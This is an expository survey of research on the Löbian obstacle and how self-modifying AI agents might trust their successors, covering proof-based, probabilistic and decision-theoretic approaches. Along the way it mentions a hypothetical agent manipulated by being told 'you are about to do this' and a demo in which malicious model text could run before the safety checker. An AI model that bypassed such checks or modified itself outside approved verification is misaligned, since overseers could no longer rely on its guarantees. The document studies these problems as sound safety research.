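Each successor is also worse at mathematics than its builder. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones according to fixed rules. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut the heads in. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Proving the general result becomes possible with an added axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. A successor one level down therefore can't prove some theorems of this kind that its builder could.

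In Fallenstein and Soares's model, carrying on unchanged is a kind of rewrite, so an agent would use up one level with every decision, not only with major upgrades. At a thousand decisions a second, an agent that started at level one billion would run out of levels in about twelve days. Its designers could instead start it at level 10^20, which would last about three billion years. This seems good enough for engineering, but it still isn't tiling, because no agent in the chain can approve another of its own kind.

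### An endless chain of different systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways to make the chain endless. The first, nicknamed "Marcello's waterfall", is due to Herreshoff. Here, one system "trusts" another if it can prove that whatever the other proves is true. In the waterfall, *T*₀ trusts *T*₁, *T*₁ trusts *T*₂, and so on forever, but no system trusts itself.

The obvious version fails. The systems differ only in their numbers, so an agent using *T*₀ can show that adding 1 to every system's number turns any proof in *T*₀ into a proof in *T*₁. Because the agent trusts *T*₁, it also trusts *T*₀, so *T*₀ is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

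The repair is to make the trust conditional. Every proof can be coded as a whole number. Let *T*ₙ contain the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that *n* is not the code of a proof that set theory contradicts itself. If set theory is consistent, no number is such a code, and an agent can confirm this for any particular *n* by decoding it. So every system in the list trusts the next one. But if the systems are built on something weaker than set theory, such as Peano arithmetic, an agent can't prove that the condition holds for all numbers at once, because that would prove that set theory is consistent, which these systems can't do. Without such a proof, the trick of adding 1 to every number no longer works.

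An agent can now have an endless line of successors, none of which uses a system weaker than Peano arithmetic. But an agent using *T*₀ can still see that *T*₀ would be inconsistent if the condition held for every number. It concludes that the condition fails for some number, and therefore that set theory contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, points out that the waterfall also leads to procrastination. The agent using *T*₀ trusts the next agent to get the button pressed, that agent trusts the one after it, and so on. The systems are unsound because each agent proves that the button will be pressed at some time, which is false. They are still consistent because, however long the agents have waited, the button could still be pressed later.

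Fallenstein later constructed an infinite sequence of sound systems. Each system trusts the next one only about statements that some condition a computer could check holds at every time, such as "For every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by *t*." "The button will be pressed at some time" is not a statement of this form, so an agent can't justify waiting by trusting its successor's proof of it.

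Fallenstein and Soares show that the restricted form can still express many goals. For example, an agent may give less weight to value the later it comes, so that the total weight of all future times is finite. At any point, the value so far plus the most that could still come is an upper limit on the final total. "The total is at least 5" then means the same as "at every time, this upper limit is at least 5", and a computer can check the limit at each time. An agent that discounts in this way can approve an unlimited sequence of rewrites, but it loses the ability to reason with its successors about goals that have no deadline and can be achieved later without loss.

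Even so, the agent can't approve an exact copy of itself, because its successor must use the next system on the list. According to the workshop summary, an agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will be safe in the future, and so may prefer to destroy itself. Waterfall agents can avoid this by changing into the next version instead, but then they would have to rewrite themselves every time they examined their own code.

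### An unknown number of steps

The second approach, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same system. *T* gains a new symbol, *k*, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. Under a new axiom, if *k* is greater than 0 and *T* proves a statement about *k*, then the statement is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. An agent can therefore trust a proof in its own system, as long as it replaces *k* with *k* − 1 in the conclusion.

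Suppose an agent may act only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong during the present step and the *k* steps after it. It is considering a successor of the same design, which would take over at the next step. If *k* is 0, the agent only has to show that the present step is safe, which it does directly. If *k* is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that its own first step and the next *k* steps are safe. The agent counts one step fewer than that proof covers, and concludes that the successor's first step and the next *k* − 1 are safe. Those are the *k* steps after the present one, so the agent has the proof it needs.

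One can show by induction on *k* that the system is consistent. If *k* is 0, the new axiom is trivially true, since it applies only when *k* is greater than 0. If all the axioms are true when *k* is some number *n*, then everything *T* proves is also true when *k* is *n*, which is what the new axiom requires when *k* is *n* + 1. The axioms are therefore true for every value of *k*. Since the agent's proofs hold whatever *k* is, someone outside the system can conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps, though the agent itself cannot.

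The design also avoids procrastination. Suppose the agent must prove that the button will be pressed within *k* steps. It can't rule out that *k* is 0, which would leave no time to wait, so it presses the button now.

But it is unclear what *k* could mean to the agent, which has to reason as if some unexplained countdown were running, although nothing in the world corresponds to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't present this system or the waterfall as a realistic set of beliefs for an AI. The trust is also incomplete, because an agent trusts a copy of itself about future decisions but not about the decision it faces now. If it sees a copy in the same situation choose an action, it can't save effort by doing the same, even though it knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe.

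One reader of the workshop summary thought the agent was right to refuse. If an agent could infer that an action is safe from the fact that it is going to take it, someone could get it to do anything by telling it "you are about to do this." The author then limited the problem to copies that had worked out the answer for themselves, which meets the objection, but the agent still can't use the copy's work. Most of the designs have similar trouble with an agent's own notes. If an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and finds it a week later, it can infer that it once had a proof, but not that the theorem is true.

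### What the formalism is not meant to show

The result doesn't prove that an AI can't safely improve itself, because it concerns agents that act only on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares write that this "is not a realistic assumption." They study such agents partly because an AI that needs to be very sure of a future version's code will probably use formal logic, as engineers do. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't rely on proofs, because one system that uses probabilities, which Christiano and others designed to get around the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same procrastination paradox.

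Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, went further and wrote that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". Soares saw the obstacle as a symptom of something researchers don't yet understand about abstract reasoning.

### An implementation in a proof assistant

The workarounds began as mathematics on paper. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of the second workaround, by then renamed model polymorphism. They used HOL4, a proof assistant like Lean. HOL stands for higher-order logic, the logic HOL4 uses.

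Fallenstein and Kumar worked with two copies of the logic. HOL4 runs the "outer" copy, and the "inner" copy is a mathematical description of HOL that the outer copy can prove theorems about. Kumar and others had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, meaning every interpretation that makes its axioms true. Fallenstein and Kumar still needed a way to get from "true in a model" to "true", so they wrote a program that takes a statement, builds a suitable model, and proves that the statement has the same meaning inside the model as outside. The result is a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves *φ*, then *φ*". This looks like the missing second line of the builder's argument.

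By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption to prove this result, in this case that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that the usual operations of set theory can't reach it from smaller sizes. Set theorists often make this assumption, but inner HOL can't use it, so the result covers only one step of trust. If inner HOL assumes *n* such cardinals, each larger than the last, outer HOL needs *n* + 1.

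The motivating example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. If no update can ever change the replacement mechanism, the problem is fairly easy. The system requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement and checks that the mechanism is unchanged. Its designers then have to establish only once that the mechanism accepts true conclusions. The problem is much harder if an update may also change the rules for accepting later updates, because each version must then ensure that whatever its successors might accept is safe.

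Fallenstein and Kumar handle the harder case by defining a version as safe for *t* updates if it and every version it allows behave safely through *t* replacements. Each replacement leaves one fewer update to worry about, which offsets the additional inaccessible cardinal that each step of trust requires. Every version can therefore demand the same kind of proof from the next. The people who verify the first version need nested cardinals for every finite *t*. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a single stronger assumption that some set theorists also use, provides a setting in which they all exist. People accept this axiom once, at the start, and the later versions don't need to prove it.

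The program that does this is about 1,800 lines long, with about 1,000 more lines of supporting proofs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, explains that Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important difficulty was indeed not obvious from the theory. HOL allows a single definition to apply to many types of object, and the model has to give each use the right meaning.

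### What the reviewers said

When Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund MIRI, it asked one outside expert and two of its own advisers to assess the paper. Their comments appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside expert knew of no earlier system in a general-purpose logic that could support reasoning about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, nested to any depth. The expert guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

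The same reviewer pointed out two gaps. Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied their method to an actual self-updating program, so nobody knew whether it would work at scale. The operating system was still only an example in the text. Fallenstein and Kumar also seemed not to have built a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need. Soares agreed and reported that the follow-up project was moving slowly because HOL needed more development first.

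Both of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the paper made progress on the logical problem, but they doubted practical AI systems would ever face it. One expected such systems to have the kind of evidence people have of their own reliability, such as a record of being right, and thought the obstacle probably wouldn't arise for them. The other expected AI systems to use logic where it helps without basing everything on proofs. Soares accepted much of this, including the prediction that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, but argued that rules of thumb are unlikely to work well if they approximate a method that fails even in theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since moved the study of tiling to agents that maximize expected utility instead of proving that their actions will succeed.

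The second adviser suggested that even an AI based on proofs would have simpler ways around the problem. One was to use a finite chain, made as long as necessary. Soares replied that finite chains help in a sense but don't address the underlying problem. The researchers didn't plan to run such agents; they wanted to know why their best models of reasoning break down when an agent reasons about itself. The other suggestion was to divide the agent into parts and let it improve some of them freely, as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. According to Soares, MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help with this problem.

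## The third view: require a proof with every change, and choose designs that are easy to check

Another reason to doubt that the Löbian obstacle matters in practice is that an AI chooses its own successor. It can look for one that is both better and easy to verify, and reject any candidate it can't prove safe, without having to determine whether every conceivable successor is safe. It may therefore be able to improve itself safely with the kind of proof engineers already use for software.

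### What a Gödel machine must prove

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out the full design of the self-rewriting machine mentioned earlier, which may change any part of its own software. It runs two routines side by side. One deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for pairs, each made up of a new program and a proof about it. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the possible environments and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Before it switches to a new program, the machine must prove a statement of this form:

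*Switching to the new program at time t has higher expected utility than continuing to run the current one.*

If the machine keeps its current program, it continues searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. But consistency isn't enough, as the procrastinating waterfall agents showed. The axioms also have to be true, including the ones about the machine's surroundings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents based on proof must assume a prior distribution over environments, meaning starting probabilities for what the world might be like. If people choose these probabilities badly, the machine can make a harmful change even when its proof is valid.

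People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive, since the first one might replace the proof search. He answered that the first proof already covers this, because the expected utility of the new program depends on every rewrite it will later make. For the same reason, the machine can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber is right about what the proof must cover, but this requirement makes the proof much harder. If the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs, the machine has to prove in advance that those rewrites will be good, and Fallenstein and Soares found that it fails at this step.

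Schmidhuber expected many useful proofs to be short, because the machine only has to show which option is better, not calculate the value of either. If a quick rewrite would double the speed of one subroutine, the machine might prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without estimating its own lifetime reward. Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that it should change its plans and set off now, and leave the exact route for later. It ignores any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, but Schmidhuber thought people couldn't make much use of such improvements either.

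The objection from Fallenstein and Soares applies even to the faster subroutine, because the machine would still act on proofs after the change. A builder could avoid the problem by choosing a successor that doesn't act on proofs.

### Steinhardt's proposal

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and program verification, made a proposal along these lines in an online discussion of MIRI's research in 2013. Steinhardt imagined a program that repeats a simple loop. It chooses an action, works out the resulting state of the world, and computes the utility of that state. The AI may replace the procedure that chooses actions, but only if it can prove a condition such as this:

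*There is a number N such that, at every step after N, the new procedure gives higher utility than the old one would have given.*

Steinhardt suspected that no program could decide this for every possible replacement, and Benja Fallenstein, who also took part in the discussion, proved it. If such a program existed, someone could write a replacement that runs the program on itself and then acts so as to make the verdict wrong. If the verdict is that the replacement meets the condition, it acts exactly like the old procedure, and so doesn't meet it. If the verdict is that it fails, it acts like some other procedure that does meet the condition.

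The AI doesn't need an answer for every replacement, because it decides which ones to consider. Existing tools for analyzing programs may report that a program has a required property, report that it doesn't, or stop without an answer. If a tool stops without an answer, the AI can try a different replacement.

Steinhardt also suggested a way to make success more likely. The AI divides the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, then draws an arrow from one piece to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. The resulting diagram is an over-approximation, meaning it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. A computer can check all the routes through a finite diagram, even if the world has infinitely many states. If no route leads to a forbidden piece, the real system will never get there. If a route does lead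 there, the system might still be safe, but this method can't prove it.

### The water tank in four pieces

The water tank from earlier, with its limits of 10 and 90 litres and its demand of 2 to 6 litres a minute, has infinitely many possible levels. The old rule only tops it up to 16 litres. Suppose that the owners now want a larger reserve, so utility is the number of litres in the tank. The AI proposes a new rule with only three settings:

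| Piece | Level now (litres) | Inflow | Level a minute later | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 to just under 30 | 10 | 14 to just under 38 | Low, Middle |
| Middle | 30 to 60 | 4 | 28 to 62 | Low, Middle, High |
| High | just over 60 to 90 | 0 | just over 54 to 88 | Middle, High |
| Forbidden | below 10 or above 90 | not needed | not needed | not needed |

None of the seven arrows from the first three pieces leads to Forbidden, so if the tank starts within its limits, it stays within them forever, whatever the households do.

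The AI also has to show that the new rule eventually gives a larger reserve. Under the old rule, the level falls by at least 2 litres a minute until it is down to 16, so after 38 minutes at most, the tank never holds more than 14 litres at the end of a minute. The new rule should do better, but the diagram doesn't prove it. Low has an arrow to itself, so one route through the diagram stays in Low forever, and Low includes levels from 10 to 14. The real tank can't follow this route, because its level rises by at least 4 litres every minute it spends in Low, but the diagram leaves out this rise.

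The AI can recover it by cutting Low into smaller pieces, at 14, 18, 22 and 26 litres. Each of the five new pieces then has arrows only to higher ones. The arrows show that the level must reach at least 26 litres within four minutes and never falls below 26 again. The new rule therefore gives a larger reserve at every minute after the 38th, which is the condition Steinhardt asked for.

The proof is easy because the AI chose a rule with three fixed inflows. For a neural network that sets a different inflow at every level, the AI would first have to find limits on the network's output across each piece. Steinhardt acknowledged the objection that this proof method is weak and would hold an AI back, but replied that such methods had been very successful on fairly complex systems. More generally, Steinhardt would let an AI adopt any change that came with a proof of safety. This would exclude changes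 that are safe but not provably so, but that didn't seem like much of a loss to Steinhardt.

### Fallenstein's reply

MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (August 2013) is an interview with a Bristol University researcher on mathematical models of behavior who had attended two of MIRI's workshops. Fallenstein told Steinhardt that MIRI's work had started with exactly this idea of requiring a proof with every change. The difficulty was that the scheme seemed to reject the safe successors that mattered most, those that would go on to improve themselves by the same method. Undecidability was not the problem, because an AI could reject some safe successors and still do well enough.

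Fallenstein also pointed out what a person must believe to trust Steinhardt's scheme. The AI starts with a safe procedure and replaces it only when it has a proof that the replacement is safe. The person concludes that the replacement will be safe because whatever has a proof of safety is safe. Fallenstein accepted this reasoning. But Steinhardt had called it naive for an AI to approve a successor on the grounds that the successor would do only what it had proved harmless. Fallenstein thought this was the same inference, so if people rely on it to approve an AI, that AI should be able to use it to approve its successor.

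Suppose each AI builds the next. People can study the first one closely, but the millionth will be built by the 999,999th, which is much smarter than they are and uses design principles they don't understand. They can trust the millionth only because the 999,999th builds only safe AIs, having been built by an AI that builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. The first AI isn't smart enough to examine the millionth in detail either, so it has to rely on the same general argument.

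Steinhardt's methods trace a program's exact behavior and might show, for example, that a loop must end because a counter decreases on every pass. Fallenstein doubted that they could extend to a program that builds a program that builds another, which then looks for the best use of whatever transistors it finds in the world. Somebody would have to show that each program reasons correctly about the next, and this kind of reasoning about reasoning runs into Löb's theorem.

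To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein proposed a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that if the emulation relied on careful but informal reasoning, it would either end up with different values or stop early because it couldn't be confident enough in each change. If each of a billion independent changes has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the emulation's values, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except formal proof.

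### What each side conceded

Steinhardt replied that the argument looked "really fishy" when applied to concrete cases. People predict their own future behavior without running into Löb's theorem, and researchers routinely prove facts about programs. They can even run an analysis tool on its own code without anything special happening. The work of Steinhardt and colleagues in program analysis suggested the opposite of what MIRI argued, and MIRI had offered no concrete counterexample.

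Another participant replied that, with analysis tools, a person usually decides in advance what property to check and what form the proof will take. The tool fills in the details and never has to assert that everything it might prove is true. An AI limited to forms of proof supplied by people would have large gaps in its abilities.

Fallenstein conceded that nobody could give a real example of an AGI that runs into the Löbian obstacle, because nobody could yet describe a working AGI. Fallenstein argued from toy models and from an expectation that a self-improving AI would use something close to formal proof for most of its changes. Fallenstein also agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, and said that a convincing argument that the brain emulation would succeed would change Fallenstein's mind.

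Steinhardt agreed that an AI can't approve a successor simply because the successor will prove its actions safe. He also accepted, with some hedging, Fallenstein's guess about where they differed. Steinhardt thought there was probably a kind of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, that avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Fallenstein could imagine this but thought it unlikely. They left most of the technical points for Steinhardt to discuss in person with Paul Christiano, who had also worked on the problem.

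The tank example suggests that each was right about a different kind of successor. The new inflow rule doesn't search for proofs, so the AI can approve it without trusting any proof it hasn't seen. If the proposed rule were instead "use any inflow rule that you can prove safe," the AI would need to know that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe before it could draw the arrows, and Fallenstein's objection would apply in full.

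An AI could avoid such successors by leaving the part that accepts changes alone and improving everything else. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes one version, in which the second agent may think but not act. A participant in the 2013 discussion gave another example. A robot bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that would kill a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that risks pressing the button. If the robot proposes to replace a slow method of sorting lists with a faster one, the module seems to have no reason to veto the change. Both methods return the same sorted list, and a proof of this doesn't depend on how the robot will use the list. The disagreement is then about how far an AI can improve before it needs to change the part that accepts changes, and neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein had evidence about that.

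### Programs whose changes carry proofs

Amin revived the idea in 2026 for programming languages that let a running program change how the computer interprets it. Researchers built several such languages in the 1980s and 1990s but found it almost impossible to prove anything about programs written in them. In 1998 Mitchell Wand showed why for one such setting, by proving that two expressions were interchangeable only if they were identical apart from the names of their variables. Even replacing a calculation with an equivalent one could change the program's behavior, because another part of the program might inspect the code and react to the difference. Amin argues that researchers should try again because proof checkers have become practical and large language models can now propose a change together with its proof.

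Amin's main example is a language in which the first item in brackets is applied to the rest, so that (+ 1 2) gives 3. Normally (2 3 4) gives no result, because 2 is a number and not a function. A program may propose a new rule under which a number multiplies whatever follows it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts this change only with a proof of the following property:

*Every call that gave a result before the change gives the same result after it.*

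Logicians call this kind of change a conservative extension. The multiplication rule is one, since it affects only calls that used to fail. The checker rejects a rule that doubles every numerical result because it would change existing results. For example, (+ 1 2) would give 6 instead of 3.

Amin's *lean-emerald*, a version of this system in about 3,600 lines of Lean, includes a proof that the property still holds after any series of approved changes. Any program that gave a result on the original interpreter gives the same result on the changed one, as long as the program doesn't modify the interpreter. With the checks turned off, the system accepts the doubling rule on top of the multiplication rule, and (2 3 4) then gives 48.

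This guarantee about a system that changes itself is real but narrow. It doesn't limit what happens in cases where the old system gave no result. Amin's *lean-green*, a related version, accepts changes that have a certain form, and that form leaves the code for numbers unrestricted, so an accepted change could make (2 3 4) return anything. In an AI that controls machinery, the commands that used to fail may be the ones that should keep failing. The property also blocks any improvement that gives a better answer to an old question, so it suits the faster sorting method much better than it would suit a robot that is learning to bake.

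The guarantee also depends on Lean's own checker and the description of the original interpreter, which people have to trust and which have to stay fixed. People also have to make sure that proposals can reach the system only through the checker. The *lean-green* documentation warns that this isn't yet true of its demonstration with a language model. Lean processes the model's text before the check, so a malicious command in that text could take effect first.

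In some versions, programs can change the rules for accepting changes. In Amin's *lean-grey*, interpreters are stacked in levels, each running the one below, and a program can replace the acceptance rule at one level by going through the level above. Amin proved that if every acceptance rule in use, and every rule available as a replacement, accepts only conservative extensions, then this remains true whatever programs do. People have to establish that starting condition from outside the system. Amin also proved that the condition can't be dropped, because under a rule that accepts everything, a program can install a change that makes basic operations such as addition return 0. Whether a program inside the system could verify the condition is an open question. Amin expects that it couldn't, for reasons like Gödel's, but has not proved this.

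A companion program, *climber*, applies the same method to the rules of proof themselves. It starts with a very simple logic, and a language model proposes new axioms, each with a Lean proof that the axiom is true. One extension adds the axiom that whatever the original logic proves is true, and the extended logic can then prove that the original was consistent. Unlike the chains of ever weaker successors in the tiling-agents work, this logic gets stronger with each step, because Lean, not the logic itself, verifies each extension. The demonstration is small. The original logic can't prove its own consistency because it has no rules for reasoning about provability, and it is far too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. Even a larger version could never add an axiom that Lean couldn't certify.

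## The fourth view: trust in a successor need not rest on proof

The agents in the last two sections accept a successor only if they can prove something about it. People usually trust each other on weaker grounds. A patient who agrees to an operation expects it to go well and doesn't ask the surgeon to prove that every cut will be right. An AI could likewise estimate the expected utility of putting a successor in charge, and switch it on if that is high enough.

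*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself. To judge a successor of the same design, the agent needs beliefs about beliefs like its own, and this self-reference causes trouble for probabilities as well as for proofs.

### Knowing your own probabilities, almost

In 2013, Paul Christiano brought an idea for dealing with this to a MIRI workshop and worked it out with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which announced the result, illustrates the problem with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

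Call the sentence *W*, and suppose an agent knows exactly what probability it gives to every statement. If it gives *W* 29 percent, then *W* is true. The agent can see this, so it should be certain of *W*. If it gives *W* 30 percent or more, *W* is false and should get zero. The agent therefore has a reason to change whatever probability it picks.

Christiano and the others avoid this by making the agent's knowledge of itself slightly imprecise. Write *P*(*φ*) for the probability the agent gives to a statement *φ*. Their reflection principle is:

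*If a < P(φ) < b, then the agent is certain that a < P(φ) < b.*

The numbers *a* and *b* can be as close together as you like, but the agent never has to know the exact value. This gives *W*, which states that *P*(*W*) is below 0.3, a stable probability. If *P*(*W*) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of *W*, so *P*(*W*) would be 1. If *P*(*W*) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that *W* is false, so *P*(*W*) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *P*(*W*) must be exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it can't tell which side of 0.3 it is on. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the value is just below 0.3, which matches *P*(*W*).

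Some margin is unavoidable. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows the problem with an exact rule under which an agent certain of a statement is also certain that it is certain of it. Take the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence." If the agent were certain of it, the rule would make the agent certain that it is certain, and therefore certain that the sentence is false. It can't be certain of both, so it isn't certain of the sentence. But the agent can follow this argument itself, which proves the sentence and makes the agent certain of it after all. Replying to a reader of the 2013 announcement, a coauthor of the announced paper called the margin a minor drawback, since programmers never rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

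MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent language of this kind can't define which of its own statements are true. The loophole has odd consequences. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* considers the sentence "My probability for this sentence is less than 1." By the same reasoning as for *W*, its probability has to be exactly 1, so the agent is certain of a false sentence. The agent is also certain that the probability is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on without end. It therefore believes that the probability falls short of 1 by an amount greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. The standard picture of arithmetic has no such numbers, so the agent has to give it probability zero.

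The proof also shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that doing so would require a computable version and a demonstration with an agent that modifies itself.

### Why Löb's argument breaks down

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents of this kind. The theorem means that a proof system can prove "if I can prove *φ*, then *φ* is true" only when it can prove *φ* itself. The closest equivalent for probabilities would be that an agent can be certain of "if I am at least 90 percent sure of *φ*, then *φ* is true" only when it is certain of *φ*.

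This is false, and "0 = 1" is a counterexample. The agent gives "0 = 1" probability zero, so by the reflection principle it is certain that it is less than 90 percent sure that 0 = 1. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement whose first half is false counts as true. The agent can therefore be certain of the statement "if I am at least 90 percent sure that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" while also being certain that 0 is not 1.

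For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step where *T* verifies the proof of the sentence *L* and so proves that this proof exists. An agent that is 90 percent sure of *L* can be certain only that it is more than 89.999 percent sure, or more than any other figure below 90. The next step requires certainty that it is at least 90 percent sure, so the proof can't continue. The gap can be as small as you like, but if it were zero, the proof would work.

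Armstrong's point removes an objection, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to trust anyone. The agent accepts the statement about 0 = 1 only because it knows it will never believe that 0 = 1. It also shouldn't want to be certain that everything it is 90 percent sure of is true, because about a tenth of those beliefs should turn out false. It needs a principle more like "if I will later be 90 percent sure of a statement, that statement is about 90 percent likely."

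### Trusting your later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable way of assigning probabilities that has nearly this property. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the prices change each day as the program runs longer and proves more theorems. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

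Suppose that each day the market trades a new version of *W*, which states that its own price that day will be below 30 cents. If traders could tell that the price would be below 30 cents, they would buy and push it up, and if they could tell that it would be higher, they would sell and push it down. Over time the price settles so close to 30 cents that no fast trader can tell which side it will fall on.

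A logical inductor also gains confidence in its own axioms, though Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving them consistent. It comes to expect no contradiction within any given length of proof, however enormous, but never becomes certain that there is no contradiction at all.

A logical inductor's beliefs about the future pass two tests. The first is that the probability it assigns to a statement today is close to the average probability it expects to assign later. Passing this test isn't enough for trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical induction, describes a reasoner that is 50 percent sure of a statement today. It expects to learn the truth tomorrow and then, irrationally, to believe the opposite. Its expected probability for tomorrow is still 50 percent, so it passes the test even though it doesn't trust its later self.

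The second test rules this out. Roughly, it is:

*P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.*

Given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95 percent, a logical inductor now assigns that statement a conditional probability of at least about 95 percent, even if its current unconditional probability is low. The exact theorem has to blur the threshold *p*, 95 percent in this example, slightly because of sentences like "The inductor will later give this sentence a probability below 50 percent." If the later probability is 50 percent or more, this sentence is false, so the inductor should now give it a conditional probability near zero instead of deferring to its later probability.

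This kind of trust would help with the registers from the tiling-agents paper, where the agent gains 20 dollars for the right pair of numbers and loses 1,000 for a wrong one. Suppose the agent's later self will write a pair only if it is more than 99 percent sure the pair is right. The agent doesn't know which pair that will be, but it expects any such pair to be right at least about 99 percent of the time. Its expected gain whenever its later self writes a pair is then at least about 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.80 dollars. So it can leave the decision to its later self without proving that the later self is never wrong.

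An important weakness of the guarantee is that it covers only the long run. If somebody set every probability to zero on day 23, the program would still count as a logical inductor. The program would recover, but the definition doesn't protect anyone who relied on it that day. The 2017 paper lists slow convergence as a drawback and adds that a logical inductor doesn't make decisions.

Turning a logical inductor into an agent creates further problems. One is that good beliefs about what will happen don't guarantee good beliefs about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 and may never settle on the $10. If it starts out believing that taking the $10 would turn out badly, it takes the $5 and never finds out that it was mistaken.

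### Agents with no wish to change themselves

The 2025 paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport deals with decisions directly. Under its definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts its later selves in this sense. Whether one agent trusts another also depends on which modifications are available.

The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A standard problem shows why they use it. A being that can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the being gives you 100 dollars, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays is worth 45 dollars on average. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you 10 dollars, and under the two most popular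 decision theories you should refuse. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay. A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays without needing to rewrite itself.

The paper covers two versions of UDT. One of them, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Its theorem assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on its outward behavior and not on how it thinks or what language its programmers used. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't involve it. For example, instead of rewiring its own circuits, a robot could pretend to use the soldering iron and then behave as if it had. Under the fairness assumption the two policies are equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

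This is correct but doesn't help much in understanding trust, because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and leaves nothing for a later self to work out. Demski and colleagues reject this setup as a model of a powerful agent for the reason behind Vinge's principle.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, then loses its memory and has to choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 dollars for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that it presses green the other time is less than one in three, red looks better. It may therefore press red both times and get 5 dollars instead of 10, so it would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

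One of the theorems for UDT 1.0 simply assumes that such problems never arise: whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of its actions at least as good. Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces the assumption with five others, which let the agent reason about how it decides:

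| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each change to the agent fixes its action in exactly one other situation, and that action is not itself a self-modification. |
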